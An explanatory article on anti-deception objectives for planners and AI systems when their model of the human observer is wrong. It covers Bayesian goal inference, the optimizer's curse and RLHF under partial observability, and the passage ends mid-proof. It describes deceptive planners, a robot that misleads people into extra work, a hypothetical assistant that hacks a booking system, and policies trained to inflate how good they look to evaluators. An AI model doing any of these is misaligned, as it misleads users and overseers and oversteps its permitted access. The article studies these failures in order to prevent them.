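# Anti-deception objectives when the planner's model of the human observer is wrong

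## What is an anti-deception objective, and why does it need a model of the observer?

An anti-deception objective is a penalty or constraint that discourages an automated planner from leaving people with false beliefs. The planner can be a robot choosing where to move, a self-driving car choosing when to brake, or a language model choosing what to write. The observer is the person who watches the planner's actions or reads its writing. She usually has less information than the planner, so she infers the rest from its behaviour, sometimes wrongly.

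An objective meant to prevent this has to use a prediction of the belief the observer ends up with (the induced belief), because the planner must choose before she reacts, and even afterwards nobody can read her belief directly. The planner makes this prediction with an observer model, which takes in the history of what she has seen and outputs the beliefs she will probably hold as a result.

### How an observer draws conclusions

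Most observer models rest on Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Write w for a possible state of the world and h for the history that the observer has seen:

P(w | h) = P(h | w) · P(w) / Σ P(h | w′) · P(w′)

P(w) is the prior, her belief in w before she saw anything. P(h | w) is the likelihood, the probability she would give to seeing that history if the world were in state w. P(w | h) is the posterior, her belief in w after seeing h. The sum runs over every state she considers possible and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. She moves her belief toward the states in which what she saw was most likely.

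Suppose a household robot leaves the kitchen and closes the door. Its owner had thought the floor was equally likely to be clean or dirty. She thinks the robot would close the door nine times in ten if it had cleaned the floor, and three times in ten if it had not. Her belief that the floor is clean therefore rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. Her neighbour saw the same thing and also began at even odds, but he thinks the robot closes every door it passes, so his belief stays at 50 per cent.

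The two of them differ only in the likelihood, which is a theory of what the robot would do in each state of the world. The robot's real habits are not in the formula, so the owner's belief would still move to 75 per cent even if the robot closed doors at random. To predict what she will believe, the planner therefore needs her theory of how the robot behaves, whether or not it is correct.

### The penalty form and the constraint form

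Let B(h) stand for the output of the observer model after history h, and w₀ for the true state of the world. Designers can write the objective in two standard ways. With a penalty, the planner looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

R(h) − λ · D(B(h), w₀)

where R is the reward for the task, D is the distance between the predicted belief and the truth, and λ is a weight that sets how much the distance counts. With a constraint, the planner maximises the expected value of R(h) alone, but only among plans that satisfy

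B(h)(φ) ≤ ε for every false proposition φ

Here B(h)(φ) is the observer's credence, or degree of belief, in φ as predicted by the model, and ε is the limit. The observer model enters both formulas through B(h), the only term in either that refers to the observer.

*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) suggests two choices for the distance D. It rewards a planner for bringing the observer's belief close to a target belief, which puts probability 1 on the truth, and measures closeness by either Euclidean distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The choice matters most when the observer is nearly certain of something false. The Euclidean distance between two beliefs is at most about 1.41, while the divergence grows without limit as the probability she gives the truth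 approaches zero.

The kitchen example shows how the penalty and the constraint differ. Suppose the floor is dirty. If the robot closes the door, the owner's predicted credence in a clean floor is 75 per cent, at a Euclidean distance of 1.06 from the truth. If it leaves the door open, her predicted credence is 12.5 per cent, at a distance of 0.18. Under the penalty with λ set to 1, the robot will close the door whenever doing so gains more than 0.88 units of task reward. A constraint that limits her predicted credence in the false state to 20 per cent rules out closing the door, however large the reward.

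The constraint has its own problem, because the owner already had 50 per cent credence in a falsehood before the robot did anything. A designer has to decide whether the limit applies throughout the plan, only at the end, or only to increases in false belief. Both forms also require the planner to know w₀. If it doesn't, it has to use its own probabilities instead.

Published planners have used constraints of this kind in different forms. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, represented belief as the set of states consistent with what the observer has seen, without probabilities. A "legible" plan must leave at most j candidate goals open at the end. Computing the belief set requires an observation model that specifies which signal each action sends to the observer, and it assumes that she knows how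 the planner's domain works.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, instead built the constraint into training, as a "shield". Training starts from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the designers know to be safe. When the learner finds a policy that scores better, the shield checks it in every possible setting of the game and rejects it if it deceives the other player in any of them. In two toy games, the shielded agent learned the best honest policy. The check doesn't use B(h), but it still needs a model of the observer, in this case the other player's policy, which the experimenters held fixed and supplied to the algorithm.

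### Observer-aware planning

Miura and Zilberstein introduced the general framework for planners of this kind, the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP). It extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of step-by-step choice, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The OAMDP adds a set of "types" the observer might think the planner has, such as different goals or abilities, and a function B that maps any history to probabilities over those types. It also lets the reward depend on those probabilities.

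One of their examples is a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk, where a pedestrian wonders whether the car is aware of her. A car rewarded only for short travel time may come up fast and stop late. A car rewarded when she believes it is aware of her starts braking immediately, because a car that was unaware of her would not.

The definition of the OAMDP describes B as "the assumed belief of the observer". In principle, B can be any function from histories to beliefs. In the Bayesian version, Miura and Zilberstein mark the probabilities with a hat because they belong to an assumed model of the observer. They also compare the OAMDP with a more general framework, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner spreads its uncertainty over many possible models of the other party and revises it as evidence arrives. Reducing this framework to an OAMDP takes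 five assumptions, one of which is that the planner knows how the observer perceives and responds. Under that assumption, the planner has no uncertainty about the observer to track, so the OAMDP doesn't represent any.

Assuming a Bayesian observer makes the planning problem easier to solve. The OAMDP is then PSPACE-complete, which is hard, but much less so than the general framework, whose difficulty is thought to grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Even so, the exact algorithm failed to solve some small maze and crosswalk problems within an hour. The experiments measured success by the reward, which depends on beliefs supplied by B, so a high score means that the assumed observer would have understood the car. Tests with human subjects were left for future work.

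*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) makes the layers explicit. The planner assumes that the observer expects it to act so as to achieve some task, and every quantity labelled "OBS" in the equations is the observer's viewpoint as the planner perceives it. The paper also extends the framework to observers who see only part of what happens, such as someone who loses sight of a robot behind a wall. In this version the planner has access to the observer's observations but not to her beliefs, so it still relies on B to reconstruct her mental state as it goes along.

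The same method works equally well for deception. Miura and Zilberstein point out that rewarding a planner for the observer's belief in a false goal makes it feint. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) built such a planner in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, where a motivating example is a delivery drone that hides its destination from possible attackers. Honest and deceptive planners of this type need the same prediction of the observer's beliefs but use it for different ends.

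### Inferring a goal from a path

In practice, B usually comes from a psychological model that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). In their model, people understand behaviour by running planning backwards. An observer assumes that the agent takes reasonably efficient steps toward its goal, and works out which goal would make the steps she saw efficient. In Bayes' rule, the goal takes the place of w and the path takes the place of h.

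The likelihood includes a parameter that specifies how efficient "reasonably efficient" is. Baker and colleagues let the probability of each action grow exponentially with β times the action's value for reaching the goal. An observer with a high β expects the shortest path and infers a lot from any detour, while one with a low β expects wandering and infers little from any action. Savas and colleagues use α for the inverse quantity, so an observer with α near zero expects only least-cost paths, and one with a very large α expects random paths and cannot tell the goals apart.

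This parameter has a large effect on what the observer infers. A robot's path so far might be the shortest way to goal A but two steps longer than necessary for goal B. If the observer began undecided, her odds in favour of A are roughly e raised to the power 2/α, counting only the best route to each goal. With the same path and prior, she is about 98 per cent sure of A at α = 0.5, 88 per cent at α = 1 and 62 per cent at α = 4.

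Baker and colleagues tested the idea on people. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway so that participants could rate how likely each goal was. The best model allowed the dot to change its goal on the way and, with β at 2.0, closely matched the ratings across 99 such stimuli. It also reproduced some subtle judgments. For example, when the dot walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, both the participants' ratings and the model's predictions were lower for the goal that the gap would have led to.

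This is evidence that the standard observer model describes something people do, but planners need more from the model than this evidence supports. The researchers averaged the ratings over all participants before comparing them with the model, so the close fit is to a typical observer, while a planner usually faces one particular person. The parameter β also does not transfer well between settings. Miura and Zilberstein set it to 1 in their mazes and to 0.25 at the crosswalk, where the differences in value between actions are much larger. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, in *Beyond rationality*, hypothesize that people judge efficiency against a baseline specific to each agent, since emotions and personal quirks affect how everyone moves. If so, a single β may not describe even one observer's judgments of different agents.

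Savas and colleagues nevertheless assume that the planner knows both α and the costs the observer has in mind, and they describe the assumption about costs as standard. They add that designers could learn these quantities from demonstrations if the observer cooperates. Most such models also assume that the observer reasons as if the agent did not know that anyone was watching, which is one of several ways they can be wrong.

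### Does deception require intent?

A planner with a wrong model of the observer can choose a plan that it rates as honest but that leaves the observer with a false belief. This can be called "unintended deception", though whether it counts as deception depends on the definition.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, follow a philosophical tradition in which deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief that one does not share. They give three conditions: the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the signaller does not believe it. Their main example is a war game. An army is strong nine times in ten, and the enemy wants to attack only a weak one. A weak army would rather retreat, but it defends its position anyway, and the enemy takes it to be strong and holds off.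 To establish intent, they ask what the army would have done if the enemy had been certain not to attack. It would have retreated, so preventing the attack was the reason for defending. (Belief gets a similar behavioural test, which requires no access to anyone's mind.)

Ward and colleagues also describe two cases that they do not count as deception. In one, a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another submarine, but noise corrupts the signal and the second submarine gets the position wrong. In the other, a tennis umpire sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. A planner with a wrong observer model is closest to the first submarine, because it is right about the world but wrong about how its message will affect the observer. The planner does not predict the observer's false belief, so it cannot have chosen the plan in order to cause that belief. On this view, "unintended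 deception" is a contradiction in terms, and "inadvertent misleading" is the accurate phrase.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception by its effect, as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of some result other than truth. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals. They define it this way because a pattern of behaviour that spreads false beliefs does harm whatever is happening inside the machine. Ward and colleagues concede that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour, which seriously weakens any test that depends on them.

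The effect-based definition does not cover every misunderstanding, because Park and colleagues exclude false beliefs that arise by accident, such as from a single misread gesture. But a wrong observer model makes the same wrong prediction each time the same situation comes up, so its errors form a pattern. Whether that pattern serves "some other result" depends on the objective. If the planner is rewarded only for the accuracy of the observer's belief, its failures look like plain error, since truth is all it pursues. If the objective also includes a task reward, as both standard forms do, the planner's search will favour misleading plans that score high on that reward and that the faulty model does not flag. Under this definition, a planner can therefore deceive unintentionally while passing its own test every time.

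A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), also defines deception by its effects. The signal must lead the receiver to a belief at odds with the signaller's own, the receiver must respond rationally to that belief, and the response must bring the signaller an actual or potential benefit. The survey uses three signs to distinguish deception from error: the misleading signal becomes more likely as the signaller gains more from it, it recurs in similar contexts, and controlled interventions show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. An investigator could apply this to the household robot without examining its internals, by varying how much the robot gains from a closed door and counting how often it closes the door on a dirty floor.

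## How does a wrong observer model cause deception or let it pass?

A planner can deceive the observer unintentionally when its observer model underestimates the false beliefs a plan would cause. When the model overestimates them, the planner rejects plans that would have misled nobody. A small factory example shows both errors.

### A faulty machine left untagged

A robot inspects machines and may put a red tag on a faulty one, but never on a sound one. A tag stops the production line, so the robot earns more task reward by not tagging. The observer is a technician who decides which machines to open up, and she knows that 30 per cent of machines are faulty and that sound machines never get tags. The anti-deception constraint limits her credence in any falsehood to 0.9. The robot now finds a fault and leaves the machine untagged.

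What she concludes depends on q, the share of faults she expects the robot to tag:

P(sound | no tag) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 · (1 − q))

A missing tag misleads her more when she relies more on the robot to report faults. If she expects it to tag half of all faults, her credence that an untagged machine is sound is 0.7 / 0.85, or 0.82. If she expects it to tag 95 per cent of them, her credence is 0.7 / 0.715, or 0.98. The formula gives 0.9 when q is about 0.74, so leaving a faulty machine untagged breaks the limit if she expects a higher rate than that.

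The planner doesn't know q and has to assume a value:

| Tagging rate the planner assumes | Tagging rate she expects | Predicted credence in "sound" | Her actual credence | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 | The robot stays silent, within the limit |
| 50% | 95% | 0.82 | 0.98 | The robot stays silent and deceives her |
| 95% | 50% | 0.98 | 0.82 | The robot stops the line needlessly |
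| 95% | 95% | 0.98 | 0.98 | The robot rightly tags the machine |

When the planner assumes 50 per cent and she expects 95, nothing inside the planner reveals the mistake. Its records show a predicted credence of 0.82, well within the limit. An auditor who checked the robot's behaviour with the same observer model would approve it too, so a wrong model can also let deception pass when this planner did not produce the misleading plan.

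The size of the error matters less than whether it puts the predicted and actual credences on opposite sides of the limit. A planner that assumes 20 per cent when the observer expects 60 is off by 40 points, but it correctly allows silence because the predicted credence (0.74) and the actual one (0.85) are both under the limit. A planner that assumes 70 per cent when she expects 78 is off by only 8 points, but it wrongly allows silence because the predicted credence (0.89) is under the limit and the actual one (0.91) is over it.

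### A bound on the induced belief

A general inequality connects the error in the observer model to the false belief that the real observer ends up with. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any one proposition. It runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with nothing in common. Let T be the belief that gives the truth probability 1, B the predicted belief and B* the induced belief. Then

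d(B*, T) ≤ d(B, T) + d(B, B*)

This is the triangle inequality, which says that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. The left-hand side is the total credence she actually gives to false states, and the right-hand side is the false credence the planner predicted plus the error of the observer model. In the factory, the planner that assumes 50 per cent predicts 0.82 and the model error is 0.16. Their sum equals her actual credence of 0.98, so the bound is exact. This happens when the model's error points directly away from the truth. Euclidean distance obeys the same inequality, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not, so a designer who uses the divergence as the penalty gets no guarantee of this form.

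A designer who knows that the model error never exceeds some number η can subtract it from the limit in advance. With η at 0.16, the planner would have to keep predicted credence below 0.74, and it could stay silent only if it assumed a tagging rate under 18 per cent. With η above 0.2, it could never leave a fault untagged, because the technician starts at 0.70 and a missing tag cannot lower her credence that the machine is sound. A crude model with an honest margin therefore makes the robot tag everything. (Planning over a set of observers is a more selective way to allow for the same uncertainty.)

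The η in this argument is an error in beliefs, and a small error in the likelihoods does not guarantee that η is small. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) explains that two likelihoods can be very close while the posteriors they produce are almost as far apart as possible. Suppose the robot occasionally flashes a light. The planner's model gives this a probability of 0.001 if the machine is faulty and 0.00001 if it is sound, while the technician has the two numbers reversed. The likelihoods differ by less than 0.001, but after a flash the planner predicts that the technician's credence that the machine is sound will be 0.02, when it is actually above 0.99.

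*Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) proves an upper bound on the distance between two posteriors, with the total probability of the evidence in the denominator. The bound is looser when the evidence is less likely, so observer models are least dependable for behaviour that people rarely see.

### Why searching for the best plan makes the error worse

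The bound applies to each plan separately. To guarantee that the robot won't deceive, the designer needs the model error to be small on the plan the planner selects, and nobody knows beforehand which plan that will be.

Suppose the planner can choose among 10,000 plans and its observer model is accurate for all but ten. Those ten mislead people, earn a high task reward by doing so, and pass the model's test. The model's average error is tiny, and a designer who checks 200 plans at random has about an 82 per cent chance of missing all ten. The planner will still choose one of them, because it picks the plan with the highest reward among those that pass.

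*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), a paper on planning in organisations, gives a general version of this point. If the estimated value of every available plan is within ε of its true value, and the search comes within δ of the highest estimate, then the chosen plan is at most 2ε + δ worse than the best one. ε counts twice because the estimate may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one. Better search reduces δ but not ε. The paper warns that ε has to cover plans nobody has tried, and that an average validation error cannot provide such a bound.

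Even random errors produce this effect, with no special link between deception and reward. When a planner picks the option with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement for a language-model system that tests several changes to itself and keeps the best-scoring one. When the noise has no bias of its own, the overstatement is

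(1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations the best candidate's score is above the average. For normally distributed scores, κ is about 1.5 with ten candidates and 3.2 with a thousand. If σ is 0.1 and half the variance is noise, the best candidate's score is too high by about 0.08 with ten candidates and 0.16 with a thousand. Under the penalty form of the objective, a plan's score includes its predicted false belief, so part of this overstatement is false belief that the model missed, and that part grows with a more thorough search.

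A pass-or-fail limit also selects for errors. In one of the paper's calculations, a harmful change is worse than the current system by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. When such a change is accepted, its measured value is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. By the same arithmetic, a plan whose true deceptiveness exceeds the limit by one standard deviation of the model's error passes about one time in six, and when it does, the model has underestimated its deceptiveness by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

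Statisticians can correct an optimistic estimate of a policy's performance after choosing the policy. But *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that these corrections don't help find a better policy if the chosen one turns out to be ineffective. Similarly, a designer could learn from a correction that the robot's plan probably misleads people, but the planner would still need an honest alternative.

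### Wrong priors

A planner's model of the observer can be wrong in several ways. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) models the observer using her prior beliefs about the agent's goal and her expectations of how the agent behaves given a goal, either of which can be wrong. A planner can also be wrong about what she sees, how far she reasons about its motives, and how she changes with experience.

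In the factory example, the planner can break the limit just by being wrong about the technician's prior. Suppose the planner is right that she expects half of all faults to get a tag, but doesn't know that she thinks only 10 per cent of machines are faulty. A missing tag then raises her credence that the machine is not faulty to 0.95. The limit is broken whenever her prior for a fault is below about 18 per cent.

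People's priors about AI systems depend on their temperament and recent experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with a simulated assistant whose accuracy was fixed at 30 per cent for grammar checking, 60 per cent for travel planning and 90 per cent for questions about images. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to rely on the assistant, saw the correct answer, and then stated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Before seeing any results in a task, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation rated the assistant's accuracy about 8 points higher out of 100.

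Experience in one task also carried over to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of a task predicted a starting belief 3 points higher in the following one, or about 4 points in a simpler version of the analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. That is debatable, since the same assistant did all three and a person might reasonably expect its abilities to be correlated. Either way, a planner that gives every user the same prior, or resets it with each new task, will mispredict some users' beliefs.

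### Wrong expectations about the planner

The tagging rate q describes what the observer expects of the planner, as does the efficiency parameter in models that infer a goal from a path. Silence is a hard case because its meaning depends entirely on what the observer thinks the planner would have said. In theory, people should treat silence as a bad sign when the other party is free to withhold bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game where a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told.

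It is therefore dangerous for a planner to assume that the observer is perfectly sceptical. A sceptical technician would expect a robot that benefits from silence to tag few faults, so a missing tag would leave her belief close to its prior of 0.70. A planner that assumed such scepticism would rate silence as harmless, even though silence would move a less suspicious technician's belief toward 0.98.

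The senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. How much the senders withheld was strongly related to those beliefs, so having a good observer model helped them mislead.

### Wrong assumptions about what the observer sees

Suppose the robot does tag the faulty machine, but on a side the technician cannot see from where she stands. The planner predicts that her credence that the machine is sound will fall to zero. But she sees no tag, and if she expects the robot to tag 95 per cent of faults, her credence rises to 0.98 even though the robot reported the fault.

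Her inference also depends on what she thinks the robot has seen. If she believes it has not reached the machine yet, she learns nothing from a missing tag and her credence stays at 0.70. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows how a planner can get this wrong. Its method steers other agents' beliefs, so it needs an estimate of what each observer believes the planner has observed. The basic version uses the planner's own observation as that estimate, which gives all observers the same likelihood at each step unless the designer adds differences in visibility. A variant instead trains a network to predict the observation from each observer's side.

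In the factory, copying leads to both unnecessary corrections and missed ones. A robot that has inspected the machine will assume the technician knows it did, and may stop the line to correct a belief she never formed. If the robot skipped the machine, it will assume its silence tells her nothing, when she actually takes it to mean that the inspection found no problems. The same kind of mistake affects training when people give feedback on behaviour they only partly see.

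### Wrong depth of reasoning about motives

Some observers take a robot's actions at face value, while others ask what the robot wants them to believe. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show how much this difference matters. In their example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Both want plenty of plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them, and the person doesn't know the robot's cost of carrying them. That cost is 0.2, low enough that a straightforward robot would carry all the plates itself.

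A trusting person assumes that the robot is being straightforward, so if it brings one plate in the first round, she concludes that carrying is hard for it. In one version of the example, she starts out fairly confident that carrying is easy for the robot, but her estimate still rises to 0.43, and she carries two plates in the next round. A person who knows that the robot may be trying to influence her isn't convinced by one plate, so the robot does best to carry everything. The trusting person ends up with a reward of 2 instead of 4.

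An honesty test has the same problem. A planner that models people as strategic would predict that bringing one plate misleads nobody and rate the plan as honest, but a trusting person would come away with an estimate more than twice the true cost.

Losey and Sadigh also tried the tactic on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum with help from a virtual robot. In some trials the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start to make the person do more of the work. Its goal was still to keep the pendulum upright, but participants' agreement that it shared this goal was only 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for an ordinary robot. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly. The sample is very small, and this robot misled people by design, but the result suggests that a planner cannot rely on confused observers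 to notice their confusion.

More observation may not correct a person's beliefs about an agent that reasons more deeply than she does. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, using models in which each agent can represent only agents that reason less deeply than itself. When a shallow reasoner watches a deeper one, all her hypotheses are wrong, so Bayes' rule can only shift her belief among them.

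The observer can still notice that the behaviour fits none of her expectations. Alon and colleagues give their simulated agents an alarm that goes off in this case. The agent then stops acting on its inferences and defends itself, for example by quitting a game. They add that an oversensitive alarm would make people see deception where there is none. A planner that predicts an ordinary Bayesian belief for someone whose alarm has gone off will be wrong.

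An experiment with people may have found an example of this. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared people with a computed observer, a standard algorithm that infers an agent's destination from its path. Some agents in the study hid their destinations, while an honest one took the best route. The researchers recruited 69 people online and warned them that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each person saw 38 paths, cut off at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their length, and estimated how likely each possible destination was.

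People were less accurate than the algorithm, even for the honest agent, and a quarter of the way along the path they did little better than chance. The researchers scored deceptiveness by how much the probability of the most likely wrong goal exceeded that of the true goal. The honest agent never scored above zero by the algorithm's estimates, but by people's estimates it scored as deceptive, on average, early in the path. The agents that hid their goals still misled people at the 75 per cent mark, by which point the algorithm had identified their true goals.

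Liu and colleagues suggest that participants suspected the honest agent of heading for a decoy. They also point out that people cannot calculate the best routes as easily as a computer. Since everyone received the warning, the experiment cannot separate the effect of suspicion from that of difficulty. Either explanation is a problem for an anti-deception planner, because a standard observer model would rate the direct path as most honest, yet early on that path left people favouring the wrong goal. The study covered only map-reading, and participants had little incentive to try hard.

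The researchers had expected the algorithm and the people to differ. They argue that planning against an observer model is optimal only if the model matches the observer's reasoning, which they call unlikely. They describe their goal-hiding agents as having no explicit model of an observer, but one of those agents still calculates, at every step, how probable each goal looks to the observer.

### Observers who learn

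An observer model that is accurate today can be wrong after a few more encounters. Suppose the technician starts out unsure of the robot's habits, as if she had seen it tag one fault and miss another. She expects it to tag half of all faults, so when a machine is untagged, her belief that it has no fault is 0.82. She then learns that the robot tagged two more faults. Her expected tagging rate rises to 75 per cent, and the next missing tag takes her belief just over the limit of 0.9. A planner with a fixed model still predicts 0.82, so it treats leaving a fault untagged as harmless even though the robot's good record has now made that silence misleading.

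*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), which plans motion in front of several observers at once, uses a simplified static observer model and acknowledges that real observers change their predictions as they see more examples. Updating the model requires some idea of how fast people learn, which the Bayesian assumption predicts poorly. Biswas and colleagues asked participants what they would believe after one more right answer and after one more wrong answer, to measure how firmly each person held a belief and so how far Bayes' rule would move it. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the rule prescribes. Less strict ways of screening the data gave figures between 0.47 and 0.49. Errors in measuring how firmly people held their beliefs could account for part of the gap.

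If the technician updated her belief by 0.52 of the Bayesian step each time, she would have to see six tagged faults, not two, before a silence exceeded the limit. A planner that assumed full Bayesian learning would stop the line needlessly in the meantime. The error is more serious when she has to unlearn something. If the robot's fault reporting deteriorates, she will keep expecting tags for longer than the planner predicts, so its silences will mislead her more than the planner estimates.

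All of this assumes that she eventually finds out which machines were faulty. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

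In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback after each conversation, in the form of the correct answer. The assistant that had always been right persuaded 95 per cent of them on the last question, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61 per cent. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the figures were 90 and 89 per cent. The third experiment randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback and ended with a question that each participant had answered correctly with great confidence. With feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded 67 per cent and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without it, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

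In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the assistant was more persuasive when it argued for true answers (81 per cent) than for false ones (48 per cent), but people did not later rely any less on an unreliable assistant. A planner that models people as having learned to discount its mistakes will therefore underestimate how many false beliefs its next mistake creates. Even with feedback, people in the first experiment who had dealt with the always-wrong assistant thought it about equally likely that it had made errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

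The third experiment also tested a one-line hint that gave the assistant's answer without any argument. Hints persuaded 17 per cent of people, compared with 42 per cent for conversations. An observer model based only on which answer the assistant gives and how reliable it has been would predict the same belief in both cases. All three experiments used psychology students and deliberately difficult puzzles, so the percentages may not transfer to other settings.

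Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, studied the opposite condition, in which the observer always finds out the truth. Their observer was a neural network that used roughly the first half of an agent's path across a grid to predict which of five goals it was heading toward. The researchers then updated the network using the full path and the true goal. Each run lasted 400 episodes, and they did 100 runs.

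Agents that planned for a fixed observer, including one of the goal-hiding agents from Liu and colleagues, misled the network at first but became steadily less effective. An agent that revised its plan after every episode also fell behind, because each revision was suited to the observer before its latest update. Only an agent trained to anticipate the observer's next update kept its destination hidden throughout. Its training relied on the observer's probabilities after every episode, which a factory robot would not normally get from a technician.

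## What happens when training assumes that people see everything?

Many AI systems have no explicit observer model. Their developers instead use people's judgements to shape their behaviour, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method still relies on an assumption about what the observer believes. Its standard form treats her rating as a judgement of what the system did, although she can only judge what she thinks it did.

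Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. She would have objected to the hacking if she had known about it, but her feedback rewards it.

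### How training learns from comparisons

In a simple form of RLHF, an evaluator compares two records of the system's behaviour and picks the one she prefers. Each record shows a state sequence s, the series of situations the system went through. Its return G(s) is the total reward, which measures how good the sequence is by her own values. The algorithm doesn't know G, so it estimates it from her choices by assuming that

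P(she prefers s to s′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(s) − G(s′))))

The parameter β measures how consistently she picks the better of two sequences. With β at 1, she prefers a sequence that is better by one point 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by three points 95 per cent of the time. Each difference in return gives a different probability, so enough comparisons reveal all the differences. These differences determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The developers then train the system to maximise expected return.

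This only works if the evaluator sees everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when she doesn't. In their model she sees a sequence of observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about what took place. These beliefs make up a belief matrix B, with a row for each possible set of observations and a column for each state sequence. She may have reached them by Bayes' rule, but the main results don't require it. She then compares records by the return she expects each one to have:

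(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

The belief matrix does the same job as the observer model in an anti-deception planner. Standard RLHF in effect replaces it with the identity matrix, which describes an evaluator who always knows exactly what happened. If each state sequence s always produces the same observations O(s), the algorithm learns the observed return:

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

This is how good s looks to her. Training therefore maximises the expected observed return, J_obs, when it should maximise the expected true return, J. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant of RLHF, has the same problem.

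The evaluator can't always fix this by answering differently. In one of the paper's examples, a system can end up in state a, b or c, and she can't tell b from c. The best action is to aim for c, although this occasionally leads to a. Whatever she answers, the algorithm learns the same value for b and c. If that value is higher than the value for a, training favours aiming for b, which always succeeds. If it is lower, training favours a. The system doesn't learn to aim for c in either case.

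J_obs equals J despite the partial view if the evaluator knows the system's exact policy and reasons perfectly. Her judgements are then right on average, even if she observes nothing. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. She would already have to know how often the system hides its failures, which is the behaviour the feedback is supposed to correct.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

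Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes in two parts. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which a sequence looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy's two overall errors are averages over everything it might do. The paper then compares the trained policy with the truly best one.

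The trained policy shows "deceptive inflation" if it has a higher overestimation error than the best policy and also a higher J_obs, which means it looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it. This fits the effect-based definition of deception by Park and colleagues, which requires no intent. The policy shows "overjustification" if it has a lower underestimation error than the best policy but also a lower J. It gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but performs worse, a trade-off she would not have wanted. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

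The central result, Theorem 4.5, is that a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs. The theorem assumes that the states fully determine the observations, that the evaluator chooses according to the formula above using the returns she expects, and that comparison data is unlimited.

The proof rests on an identity. Since E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G for every sequence, the same holds for the averages:

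E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

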